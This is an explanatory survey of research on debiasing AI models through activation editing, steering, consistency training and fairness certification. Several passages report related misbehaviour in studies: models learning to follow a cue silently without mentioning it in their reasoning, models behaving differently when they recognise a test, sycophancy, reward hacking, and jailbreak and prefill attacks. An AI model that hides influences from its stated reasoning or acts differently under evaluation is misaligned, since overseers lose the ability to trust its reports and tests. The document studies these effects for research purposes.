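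| Hiring | 8.6, 5.3 | 64%, 67% |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.3, 2.7 | 66%, 70% |
| Admissions with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5, 3.1 | 41%, 4% |
| Admissions with race stated in the profile | 22.3, 4.8 | 54%, 74% |

The last three rows show whether the subspace learned from admissions works elsewhere. It worked for hiring, but when the profile became a bulleted list, the edited model rejected almost everyone. A low bias score means little in that case, since a model that rejects every applicant scores a perfect 0. Deleting 500 random dimensions made the model do this on the original admissions task. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but so did averaging the layer's entire representation over a batch of applicants. On LLaMA, the edit cut admissions bias by 32%, failed on hiring, and transferred even less well.

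### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams measured bias. Karvonen and Marks report the gap between groups' average acceptance rates, while Nguyen and Tan measure disagreement between decisions on the same qualifications. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring test, acceptance rates ranged from 62% for Black names to 69.5% for White names before editing, and from 66% to 67.5% afterwards. The spread shrank from 7.5 points to 1.5, so the edit would look almost completely successful by Karvonen and Marks's measure. But Nguyen and Tan's bias score fell by only 38%, because many individual decisions still depended on the name.

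That doesn't explain the failure on bulleted lists, where the location of the edit may matter. If an engineer edits only the last token at one layer, later layers can still copy information about race from the name's tokens. Editing every token at every layer prevents this. The size of the subspace probably matters too, because five hundred dimensions can hold a lot besides race, including whatever Gemma uses to process a particular prompt format. Averaging all of that could easily disrupt the decision.

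The training texts differed as well. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two general reasons why a direction may not transfer. The direction may capture something that only correlated with the concept in the training texts, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts.

They demonstrated the first problem with singular and plural subjects in GPT-2. In the training sentences, 95% of singular subjects stood alone and 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause. A difference-in-means direction identified number correctly 93% of the time on similar sentences, but it tracked sentence structure instead of number. Its accuracy therefore dropped to 50% when structure and number were unrelated and to 6% when the pattern was reversed.

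The second problem appeared in toxic statements about different social groups. Karlekar and colleagues fitted a shared toxicity direction for one GPT-2 layer, plus a correction for each target group. Adding the corrections raised accuracy from 64% to 76%, so the layer seems to encode toxicity somewhat differently for each group. In a larger model, however, the shared direction did better without the corrections.

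Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace on one prompt template, so it could easily have picked up features of that template. Karvonen and Marks used a dataset with 116 templates for decisions such as hiring and credit, which should average out most such features. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different models and different ways of locating race in the activations. Running both methods on the same models and prompts would test it.

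### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

An ideal edit would stop a model from using race where it is irrelevant, but the model would still encode race and could recognise it elsewhere. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether such an edit is possible in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to match names to races or genders, which requires real knowledge; professions to races or genders, which invites stereotypes; and professions to levels of education.

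The researchers broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and set some of them to zero. In one method, these were the features that contributed most to the model's answer (attribution), and in another, those that correlated most strongly with a demographic label. They measured bias as the distance of the model's answers from an even split between groups or, for education, from official employment statistics.

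Attribution worked fairly well for gender and race. Removing features found in the gender-name task reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. Removing the corresponding race features reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and cut name recognition by 2.1%. Many of the removed features responded to formal or technical language rather than explicit mentions of race or gender, which may be why the model could still recognise names.

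Other choices made bias worse. Removing only the race features that both methods had selected could increase racial stereotyping by over 95%. In the education task, removing the features selected by attribution increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Removing those selected by correlation reduced bias by about 31%. Even the successful race edit made answers about janitors and carpenters less balanced, although it made answers about sheriffs and engineers more balanced.

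Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, found a likely reason for such reversals. They switched off the neurons that responded most strongly when a prompt's demographic term changed. Some of these neurons pushed the model towards a stereotype and others against it, so switching them off could raise or lower overall bias. The strength of a neuron's response to race therefore doesn't show which way it pushes the decision.

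Shan and Mueller's results show that stereotyping and recognition are partly separable in this model. But the 34% reduction still leaves about two thirds of the racial bias, and guessing a janitor's race is a different task from evaluating a janitor's application.

### Steering a model of tabular data

Anderson and colleagues used TabPFN, a transformer for tables, to predict urinary tract infections in young children and, from the COMPAS records, whether defendants would reoffend. For each dataset, they compared records in which they had changed only race with records that an 8-billion-parameter language model had rewritten. They discarded 32% of the rewritten infection records and 23% of the rewritten COMPAS records for violating causal relationships that an algorithm had inferred from the data. That algorithm assumes linear effects and no hidden confounders, so the remaining records fit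 a rough model of the data but may still be wrong about individuals.

They measured the effect of race as the average absolute change in predicted probability between a record and its counterfactual. Switching off layer 10 reduced this effect by 1.6%, more than switching off any other layer did. They steered the model at that layer, using the difference between activations on original and counterfactual records. The table gives the results at the steering strength they chose.

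| Source of the steering vector | Tested on | Change in the effect of race | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, flips | Infection | −0.154 | −5.5 |
| Infection, flips | COMPAS | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, flips | COMPAS | +0.165 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| COMPAS, flips | Infection | −0.125 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Infection, rewritten records | Infection | −0.021 | 0 |
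| Infection, rewritten records | COMPAS | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, rewritten records | COMPAS | −0.046 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| COMPAS, rewritten records | Infection | −0.088 | 0 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight cases. In the other, it fell modestly at low strengths and then rose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that flipping race while leaving correlated features unchanged produced a misleading vector. Vectors from flipped records reduced the effect of race more than vectors from rewritten records, but usually lowered accuracy more too. Anderson and colleagues suggest that part of a flip vector reflects unrealistic records rather than race. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of records also differed in size, with only 271 rewritten pairs left for infections.

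The method has a more basic problem. Affine editing gives two matched records the same reading, but steering adds the same vector to both:

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

The difference at that layer therefore stays the same. The gap in predicted probabilities can still shrink, because probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%. For example, if one record has log-odds of 0 and its counterfactual has 1, their probabilities are 50% and 73%. Adding 3 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 95% and 98%. The gap falls from 23 points to 3, although race still shifts the log-odds by 1. Anderson and colleagues don't report log-odds or a comparison with random vectors, so some of their reductions may come from this flattening.

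They also split the effect into direct and indirect parts, and most of the reduction was in the direct part. They interpret this as a reduction in the effect of race itself rather than effects through correlated features. But their formulas define the indirect effect as whatever passes through the saved activations of layer 10, and the direct effect as the rest. Both parts therefore describe routes inside the network rather than routes through a patient's history or a defendant's record. With simple flips, no other input changes, so correlated features cannot carry any of the effect. Oddly, steering at layer 10 also mainly reduced the effect that bypasses that layer, which flattening of the final probabilities could explain.

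### What a smaller gap establishes

Karvonen and Marks measured average gaps, so their result is evidence of output parity. As in the hiring audits, averages can be equal even when many pairs receive different decisions, so an auditor has to count those pairs to test whether an edit achieves counterfactual invariance.

Even if the split pairs disappear, the edit may have removed more than the factor. Suppose the reading along the race direction is r = A + C, where A reflects race and C reflects how technical the résumé sounds, and the model's score is Q + r, where Q is the rest of the score. Setting r to a constant gives matched candidates equal scores, but it also removes C for everyone. If C is relevant to the job, the model now judges candidates less well, and a general exam like MMLU might not detect the loss. An engineer can check for this by measuring whether the model still responds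 to experience and other qualifications as it did before the edit.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) include a check of this kind in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They set an application's gender reading to a neutral value, then push it in each direction within a range calibrated on the model's own outputs, which avoids the extreme pushes that Tripathy and Buckmann used on mortgage decisions. Cyberey and colleagues report that the pushes change decisions in models that look unbiased from outside, with little effect on other relevant variables. However, they deliberately build the gender direction from texts that include stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns. This captures more of what a model associates with gender, but in a hiring task the direction could also carry information about a candidate's occupation.

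An engineer should also compare the edit with random edits of the same size. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), suppressing hazard-related concepts in a model that detects medical hazards disrupted 53% of its correct detections, but suppressing random concepts disrupted 62%. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the hazard-related concepts.

An edit can also miss part of the factor. Suppose the score is Q + r + s, where r depends on names and s depends on languages and hobbies. Fixing r removes all the bias in a test that varies only names, but s still affects real applicants. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that, across 18 models, languages helped reveal ethnicity in anonymised Singaporean résumés and hobbies helped reveal gender. Résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those with cues associated with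 Malay and Indian women. The college test by Karvonen and Marks is encouraging because it used a cue that the edit had not learned from, but it covered only four colleges and two racial groups. Simai and colleagues warn that removing too little of a factor can give a false sense of protection. This is especially likely when an edit learned from names is audited by swapping names.

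## Training a model to process matched inputs alike

To train a model on matched inputs, an engineer supplies pairs that differ only in the forbidden factor and adjusts the model's weights until it treats both inputs in each pair alike. Editing the model's activations requires finding a direction for the factor first, and the edit misses whatever lies outside that direction. Training avoids this search, but someone still has to decide whether the final answer, the whole response or the activations behind it must be alike.

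### Penalising differences in output

The oldest approach penalises different outputs. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied it to classifiers that detect toxic comments. They replaced words that name one group with words that name another, turning a comment x into a comment x′, and trained the classifier to minimise

prediction error + λ |f(x) − f(x′)|

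where f is the classifier's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Classifiers that were accurate overall had often scored the two comments differently. The penalty reduced these differences without lowering overall accuracy.

Some swaps change more than the group mentioned. "Black power" and "white power" are slogans of very different movements, and comments that contain the second are more likely to be toxic. Penalising the classifier for treating the two differently would teach it to ignore a real difference in meaning.

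An engineer without reliable matched pairs can instead penalise a statistical link between the scores and the factor. Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that the right penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, a result summarised in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a model reads reviews and predicts how satisfied each customer was. Each customer's satisfaction influenced what they wrote. If one group received worse service, its members were less satisfied, and a model that ignores group membership will still give them lower scores on average. The penalty should therefore compare groups only among equally satisfied customers, as equalized odds does. Now suppose the model predicts the mark an examiner will give an essay. In this case, the text influences the mark. If group membership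 affects the essays' style but not their content, a model that relies only on content will give both groups the same distribution of scores, so the penalty should compare everyone in each group, as demographic parity does. Using this penalty on the reviews would push the model to give both groups similar scores even though one received worse service.

Neither penalty guarantees counterfactual invariance, because groups can match while individual decisions change, as in the coin example.

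### Pulling the activations together

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison inside the network. The aim was to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes. Each pair consisted of a multiple-choice question (the clean prompt) and the same question with the user's stated preference for a wrong answer (the wrapped prompt).

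Before training, they used activation patching to test whether equal activations would help. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they patched activations from the clean prompt into every layer and token position of the run on the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 raised the rate to 65%. They attribute the 14% of failures under full patching to factual errors or to the user's suggestion influencing the model after patching stopped and the response began.

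Patching needs a clean copy of every prompt, which a company won't have in ordinary use. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead teaches the model to produce the clean activations by itself. It minimises

average over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h_{θ,ℓ,t}(wrapped) − h_{θ₀,ℓ,t}(clean)‖²

θ denotes the weights during training, and θ₀ denotes the weights before training. The clean target uses θ₀, so it stays fixed. If it could change, the network could reduce the loss by giving every prompt the same uninformative activations.

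The positions t cover only the longest run of final tokens that the two prompts share. If the user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks the question, the shared part is the question. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all positions, but training became unstable. Matching only the shared ending weakens the method when the extra text comes at the end of the prompt, because the shared part is then only a few formatting tokens.

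They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier output-level method from Chua and colleagues. BCT trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the same answer, word for word, that the original model gave to the clean prompt.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, untrained | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
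| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods did about equally well. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to fail or to do far better, because it constrains the computation more directly. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT gained 15 points, compared with 37 for patching. Training left some distance between the activations, and without assumptions about the later layers, even a small distance can change an answer.

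In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though it made the answers more alike. ACT brought the activations together but barely made the model more likely to produce BCT's target responses. An engineer who trains a model for equal outputs therefore can't assume that its internal computation has become more equal too.

BCT was much better than ACT at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the share of successful attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On one set of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, the share the model answered fell from 98% to 73% after BCT and to 95% after ACT.

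### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two variants. One matches the intermediate values inside each MLP, using a loss of one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and wrapped vectors. The other, attention consistency training (AttCT), matches how each attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens. Both variants train only the attention weights, so the network can improve only by changing what information it moves between positions.

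Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced the tendency to follow users' suggestions on one held-out test to about 2% of its original level, and the MLP variant reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT. ACT did best on a second test.

ACT and the two variants seem to change the network in much the same way. Gautam and colleagues measured how each method shifted the activations of Gemma 3 4B and found that these three shifts pointed in similar directions, while BCT shifted the activations in a different direction. They then took questions that one of the trained models got right but on which the untrained model followed the user. Copying a single middle-layer activation from the trained model into the untrained one on these questions recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy.

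All three internal methods failed when the extra text came after the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own response, such as "Yes, absolutely". A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations on the prompt are the same with or without those words. Gautam and colleagues explain that this leaves the internal methods nothing to train on. BCT, which trains on the response itself, reduced the attack's effect to zero.

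The internal methods also made Gemma 3 27B worse in long conversations where the user kept rejecting its answers. The model began to write as if distressed, and only BCT prevented this. But this training raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%, probably because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check what influenced a decision. BCT can make this check less useful because its target responses come from clean prompts and so never mention the user's suggestion. A model can match them either by ignoring the suggestion or by following it without mentioning it.

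Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for silent following in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained both models to resist one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, which the user claims to have read somewhere. They then tested the models on very hard exam questions with six types of cue. For each question, they compared one answer given with the cue and one without it. Where the answer switched to the cued option, they counted how often the response referred to the cue.

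After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, even with types of cue absent from training. A control version trained only on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so the drop came from the consistency training, not from fine-tuning in general.

Chance, rather than concealment, might explain part of this drop. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some switches happen with no influence for the model to report. If training removes most of the real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and mentions fall even if the model reports every real influence. The result for GPT-OSS-20B on unfamiliar cues is more convincing evidence of concealment, because mentions fell substantially even though BCT did not significantly reduce switching there on average.

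### Matching rates instead of responses

Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), leaves the wording free. It samples many responses to the prompt with the cue and many to the prompt without it, and uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued answer equally often in both cases. Let T be 1 if a response chooses the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share that do so with the cue, and p_ref the share without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

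r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose a model chooses the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. Both rewards are zero when the two rates are equal. A response that discusses the cue and then rejects it gets the same reward as one that chooses another answer without mentioning the cue.

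BCT reduced switching more than RMCT did on the type of cue used in training. On the other five types, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but RMCT did better with GPT-OSS-20B, which BCT had made more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. RMCT did not significantly reduce either model's mentions of any unfamiliar cue, but it reduced GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the cue used in training.

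RMCT therefore doesn't guarantee openness. If almost every sampled response that mentions the cue also follows it, penalising responses for following the cue also penalises mentioning it. The measure of openness is also lenient, because it counts indirect references that a person who didn't know about the cue might miss. The reward depends only on how often the model picks the cued answer, so the cue could still shift the model between the remaining options. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that matches the rate of every possible answer.

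RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions for RMCT, with two prompts per question and 128 responses to each prompt, or 16,384 responses in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

They also propose RMCT for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Signs of a test can be spread throughout a prompt, so nobody can be sure of removing them all. RMCT doesn't require removing them, because it can match how often a model shows some behaviour across many prompts that vary in how much they look like tests. The engineer could use realistic prompts as the reference, which would make the model behave in tests as it does in ordinary use, including any misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training could then address faults that the tests had missed.

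Nobody has yet shown that this works. A model might learn to be consistent only in situations like those in its consistency training, and developers would then trust their tests too much. For now, Imran and colleagues recommend training a separate copy of the model this way and comparing it with the original. If the two behave very differently in a test, that would suggest the original was responding to signs of testing, though the training could also have changed the copy in other ways.

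### Four methods on the same data

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT using the same questions and two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In training, the user's suggestion always came before the question, but in the tests it also appeared in other positions.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but the effect usually depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When the suggestion came first, every method reduced how often the models followed it by at least 80%. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT achieved reductions of only 14% to 28%. Training BCT with suggestions in four different places made it work for suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved its effect on suggestions at the start.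 The effect of RMCT on Llama depended least on position. On Gemma, RMCT looked better than it was, because the trained model answered D to 54% of the questions that contained no suggestion, and a model that favours D appears to resist every suggestion of A, B or C.

The training also left the original mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion to the model's answer. After training, they gave these heads the activations the heads would have had without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. ACT and AttCT seem to work mostly in earlier layers, where they may reduce how much of the suggestion reaches these heads. A suggestion that gets past the earlier layers can therefore still change the answer through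 these heads.

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues consider this a defect because they think a good method should preserve the benefit of correct suggestions. But if a user's opinion is a forbidden factor, counterfactual invariance requires the model to ignore it even when it is right. The finding is a problem only if opinions should sometimes count as evidence, as a doctor's opinion about a patient might. In that case the training pairs are wrong, because they treat every opinion as irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues tried giving BCT different targets when the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened BCT's effect on both correct and wrong suggestions.

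### Copying the wrong behaviour

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails by giving open models one of several faults and then applying seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT.

| Fault | Average change after ACT (points) | Average change after BCT (points) |
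|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful data) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is compatible with chance. Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answered clean prompts. The models in the earlier study usually answered them well, so training taught them to answer wrapped prompts well too. The models deliberately made sycophantic were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so training taught them to give sycophantic answers to wrapped prompts. Irpan and colleagues had anticipated this danger in their jailbreak experiments and kept only requests that the model refused when they were undisguised.

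Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking models tried many tricks. This explanation fits the results, but they tested only four faults, and one of those, reliance on accidental patterns in the data, showed no clear trend. Ordinary post-training seems to offer some protection. Across the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models without post-training and left it almost unchanged in the versions with it.

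The same problem applies to race, since a model that gives everyone equally poor financial advice satisfies every consistency objective. Demographic training pairs also usually lack a clean prompt to use as the target. If one prompt mentions a Black customer and the other a white customer, using either as the target makes that group's treatment the standard for both.

### How reinforcement learning widens demographic gaps

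Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained on both prompts together, so they didn't have to choose a standard group. They wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes models treat groups differently, and whether an extra objective could prevent this.

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that never refer to a person. This model treated groups roughly equally but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and a second network, the reward model, scores them. GRPO makes responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely.

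The reward model was itself biased. When Demir and colleagues changed only the race or gender in the prompt, it scored identical responses higher, on average, under the white or male version:

| Who the model wrote the response for | Extra score under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White person | 0.331 |
| Black person | 0.153 |
| Man | 0.379 |
| Woman | 0.088 |

For race, these figures amount to a general preference of about 0.24 for white prompts, plus a bonus of about 0.09 for any response scored under the prompt it was written for. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so it cancels the general preference but not the bonus, which rewards the model for tailoring its answers to each group.

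As expected, GRPO made the model more helpful but less even-handed. The gap between groups widened on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. The model also became less accurate on questions that require equal treatment. Its open-ended answers got worse on all four of the study's criteria: giving the same advice, assuming the same level of ability, keeping the same tone, and avoiding unrequested remarks about race or gender.

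### Four ways to compare the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four additions to GRPO. One, response matching, penalises differences between the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts, given the same response so far. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she", so the other three compare scores instead.

Reward symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and uses the average as the reward. But averaging doesn't penalise a difference between the two scores. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats a response that scores 5 under both.

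Reward expectation matching targets the difference directly. If μ and μ′ are the average scores of the responses to the two prompts, it adds the loss

½(μ − μ′)²

This comparison is also flawed because reward models learn by comparing responses to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The transformed version therefore scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. For example, it takes the responses written for a man, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the responses written for her. It then repeats the comparison under the man's prompt.

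| Objective | Faults that remained in open-ended answers |
|---|---|
| Response matching | Short demographic phrases, after which the two answers drifted apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested demographic commentary |
| Reward expectation matching | Changes in substance, and references to identity or diversity in only one answer |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

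All four slowed the growth of demographic differences while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness. The transformed version got the highest scores for its open-ended answers. However, none of them treated demographic groups as equally as the starting model did. Reward expectation matching, for example, ended with a far larger DiscrimEval gap than it started with. The reward model gave higher scores to tailored answers throughout training, and the extra objectives only counteracted this effect without removing it. Demir and colleagues plan to work on reward models that ignore irrelevant demographic cues, which would address the cause.

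### Equal choices, different advice

Fixed-choice tests missed much of this. On BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the model trained with GRPO alone looked less biased than the starting model, although its open-ended answers had become worse on every criterion. Response matching also did well on fixed-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers.

In one example, the model trained with response matching described the role of a "male change management executive" and then of a female one. The first answer covered strategy, risk and performance, and added that gender doesn't matter. The second described the woman as a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" and credited women with better listening skills and stronger empathy. Yet the average difference between the model's next-token predictions under the two prompts was close to zero.

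Small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose one prompt gives the model an extra 1% chance, at each token, of starting a remark about gender. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one such remark is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Once the remark appears, the rest of the answer tends to build on it. These differences can't accumulate in a multiple-choice test that scores only a single letter.

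The open-ended scores also have weaknesses. Three language models judged the answers one at a time. Each had to predict how it would judge the same answer if the person belonged to the other group, so it might miss a difference that would be obvious with the two answers side by side. The judges' agreement was only fair after correction for chance, though averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

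### When demographics should matter

Making every pair of answers the same would also be a mistake. Someone who asks for notable female filmmakers needs a different list from someone who asks for male ones. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes:

- Invariant (1,737 pairs): both people should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions.
- Dependent (379 pairs): a correct answer needs the demographic information, for instance because it changes a medical risk.
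- Agnostic (466 pairs): either approach is reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

One language model wrote the pairs, and another classified them under a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with experts in the field. The classes involve the same kind of judgment as choosing which causal routes are fair. The team acknowledges that people may dispute the classes, and it plans to release the pairs but not the scoring criteria.

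A further experiment used a mixture of prompts and applied the matching objectives only to the invariant pairs. It used ordinary rewards for the dependent pairs and for prompts that involve no person. The judges' scores for answers to dependent prompts fell during training with GRPO alone, but stayed close to their starting level with reward symmetrization or the transformed objective. Both methods also produced better answers to invariant prompts than GRPO alone. With either method, the model had therefore learned, at least partly, when to use demographic information.

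However, the separation was incomplete. In this mixed training, the DiscrimEval gap grew as large with either objective as with GRPO alone. The transformed objective also made the model less accurate than GRPO alone did on multiple-choice questions where the groups actually differ, so training it to treat people alike had also affected some cases where it shouldn't.

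## What can be guaranteed and under which assumptions

Training and editing can make a network's activations on matched inputs more similar, but similarity alone doesn't prove that the decision ignores the factor. Suppose all the information behind a decision must pass through one point in the network. Let h and h′ be the activations there for two matched inputs, and let g be the rest of the computation, so the two scores are g(h) and g(h′). If h = h′, the scores are identical for any g, and so are the decisions.

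Activations are rarely exactly equal, so a useful guarantee has to allow for small differences. A function g is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|g(h) − g(h′)| ≤ L‖h − h′‖

If the activations differ by at most e, the scores therefore differ by at most Le. Suppose L is 20 and an application scores 0.3 above the cut-off, which is its margin. If e is 0.01, the matched application's score differs by at most 0.2, so both get the same decision. If e is 0.02, the limit is 0.4, which exceeds the margin, so the same decision is no longer guaranteed, although the two may still agree.

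For a deep network, L can be very large. The simplest way to bound it is to multiply the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a margin of 0.3, e would then have to be below about 0.0003. It would have to be even smaller for applicants close to the cut-off, whose decisions a small bias is most likely to change.

A low training loss doesn't establish the required e, because the loss averages the squared gaps in activations, while e must bound the largest gap. Suppose 99 training pairs have no gap and one has a gap of 0.1. The mean squared gap is 0.1²/100 = 0.0001, the same as if all 100 pairs had a gap of 0.01. With L = 20 and a margin of 0.3, a gap of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.2, which guarantees the decisions for all 100 pairs. A gap of 0.1 gives a bound of 2, nearly seven times the margin. Even the maximum gap over the training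 pairs would not cover an applicant who was not among them.

### The way around a matched position

The guarantee also assumes that information about the forbidden factor can't bypass the matched activations, but in a transformer it usually can. Suppose an engineer makes the last token's activations at layer 20 identical for two applications with different names. At layer 21, attention can carry information to the last token from earlier positions, including those of the name, where the activations still differ. The name can therefore still affect the decision.

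Matching the last token's activations at every layer closes this path for a single-token answer, because the model predicts the next token from that token's final-layer activations. It doesn't protect a longer answer, because each new token the model writes can attend directly to the name or the user's opinion. Irpan and colleagues suspected this kind of leak when some answers still followed the user's suggestion after full patching.

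For a complete guarantee, the matched point has to include every position that later computation can read. If all positions match exactly at one layer, everything after that layer is the same for both inputs. This condition is demanding because it covers the positions that hold the name. Two names may also split into different numbers of tokens, in which case their positions don't line up.

### Proofs for small networks

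For small networks, researchers can avoid estimating L and check the decision directly. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work between three parties. A regulator defines which people count as similar. A data producer trains an encoder that gives similar people similar representations, and a data consumer trains a classifier on those representations. The certificate for one person then takes two steps:

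1. The producer computes the largest distance ε between this person's representation and that of anyone similar.
2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same decision everywhere within ε of this person's representation.

Both steps use mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding exact solutions to optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. If both succeed, everyone similar to this person gets the same decision. The consumer needs to know only the representation and ε, not the regulator's definition.

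Ruoss and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training on several datasets. In the table, "categories" means the similarity rule concerned only categorical attributes, and "categories and numbers" means it also allowed small differences in numerical ones.

| Dataset and similarity rule | Accuracy, ordinary and fair training | People certified, ordinary and fair training |
|---|---|---|
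| Adult, categories | 83.3%, 83.1% | 79.9%, 100% |
| Adult, categories and numbers | 83.3%, 81.3% | 47.5%, 97.6% |
| COMPAS, categories | 65.6%, 66.3% | 90.9%, 100% |
| COMPAS, categories and numbers | 65.6%, 63.7% | 30.9%, 75.6% |
| Law school, categories | 84.4%, 84.4% | 25.6%, 51.1% |
| Law school, categories and numbers | 84.4%, 84.5% | 11.6%, 28.9% |

Uncertified people have not necessarily suffered discrimination, because the region within ε is larger than the set of similar people's representations. The proof can therefore fail because of a point that does not represent any similar person. The low law school figures come from a training run in which fairness had little weight.

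If similar people may differ only in race, a simpler proof is to run the model once for each race and compare the answers. The optimisation is more useful when numbers can vary, because there are then infinitely many similar people to check. But some people near the cut-off must then fail certification. If a small change in income could never alter a decision, a chain of small changes would connect the poorest applicant to the richest, and everyone would get the same answer.

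Certifying people one at a time also gives no guarantee for anyone else. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) points out that individual fairness is a global property, because it concerns every pair of inputs that differ only in protected attributes. The paper therefore encodes two copies of the network in a single optimisation problem, with the same permitted inputs and different protected ones. The solver either proves that no such pair is treated differently or returns a pair that is.

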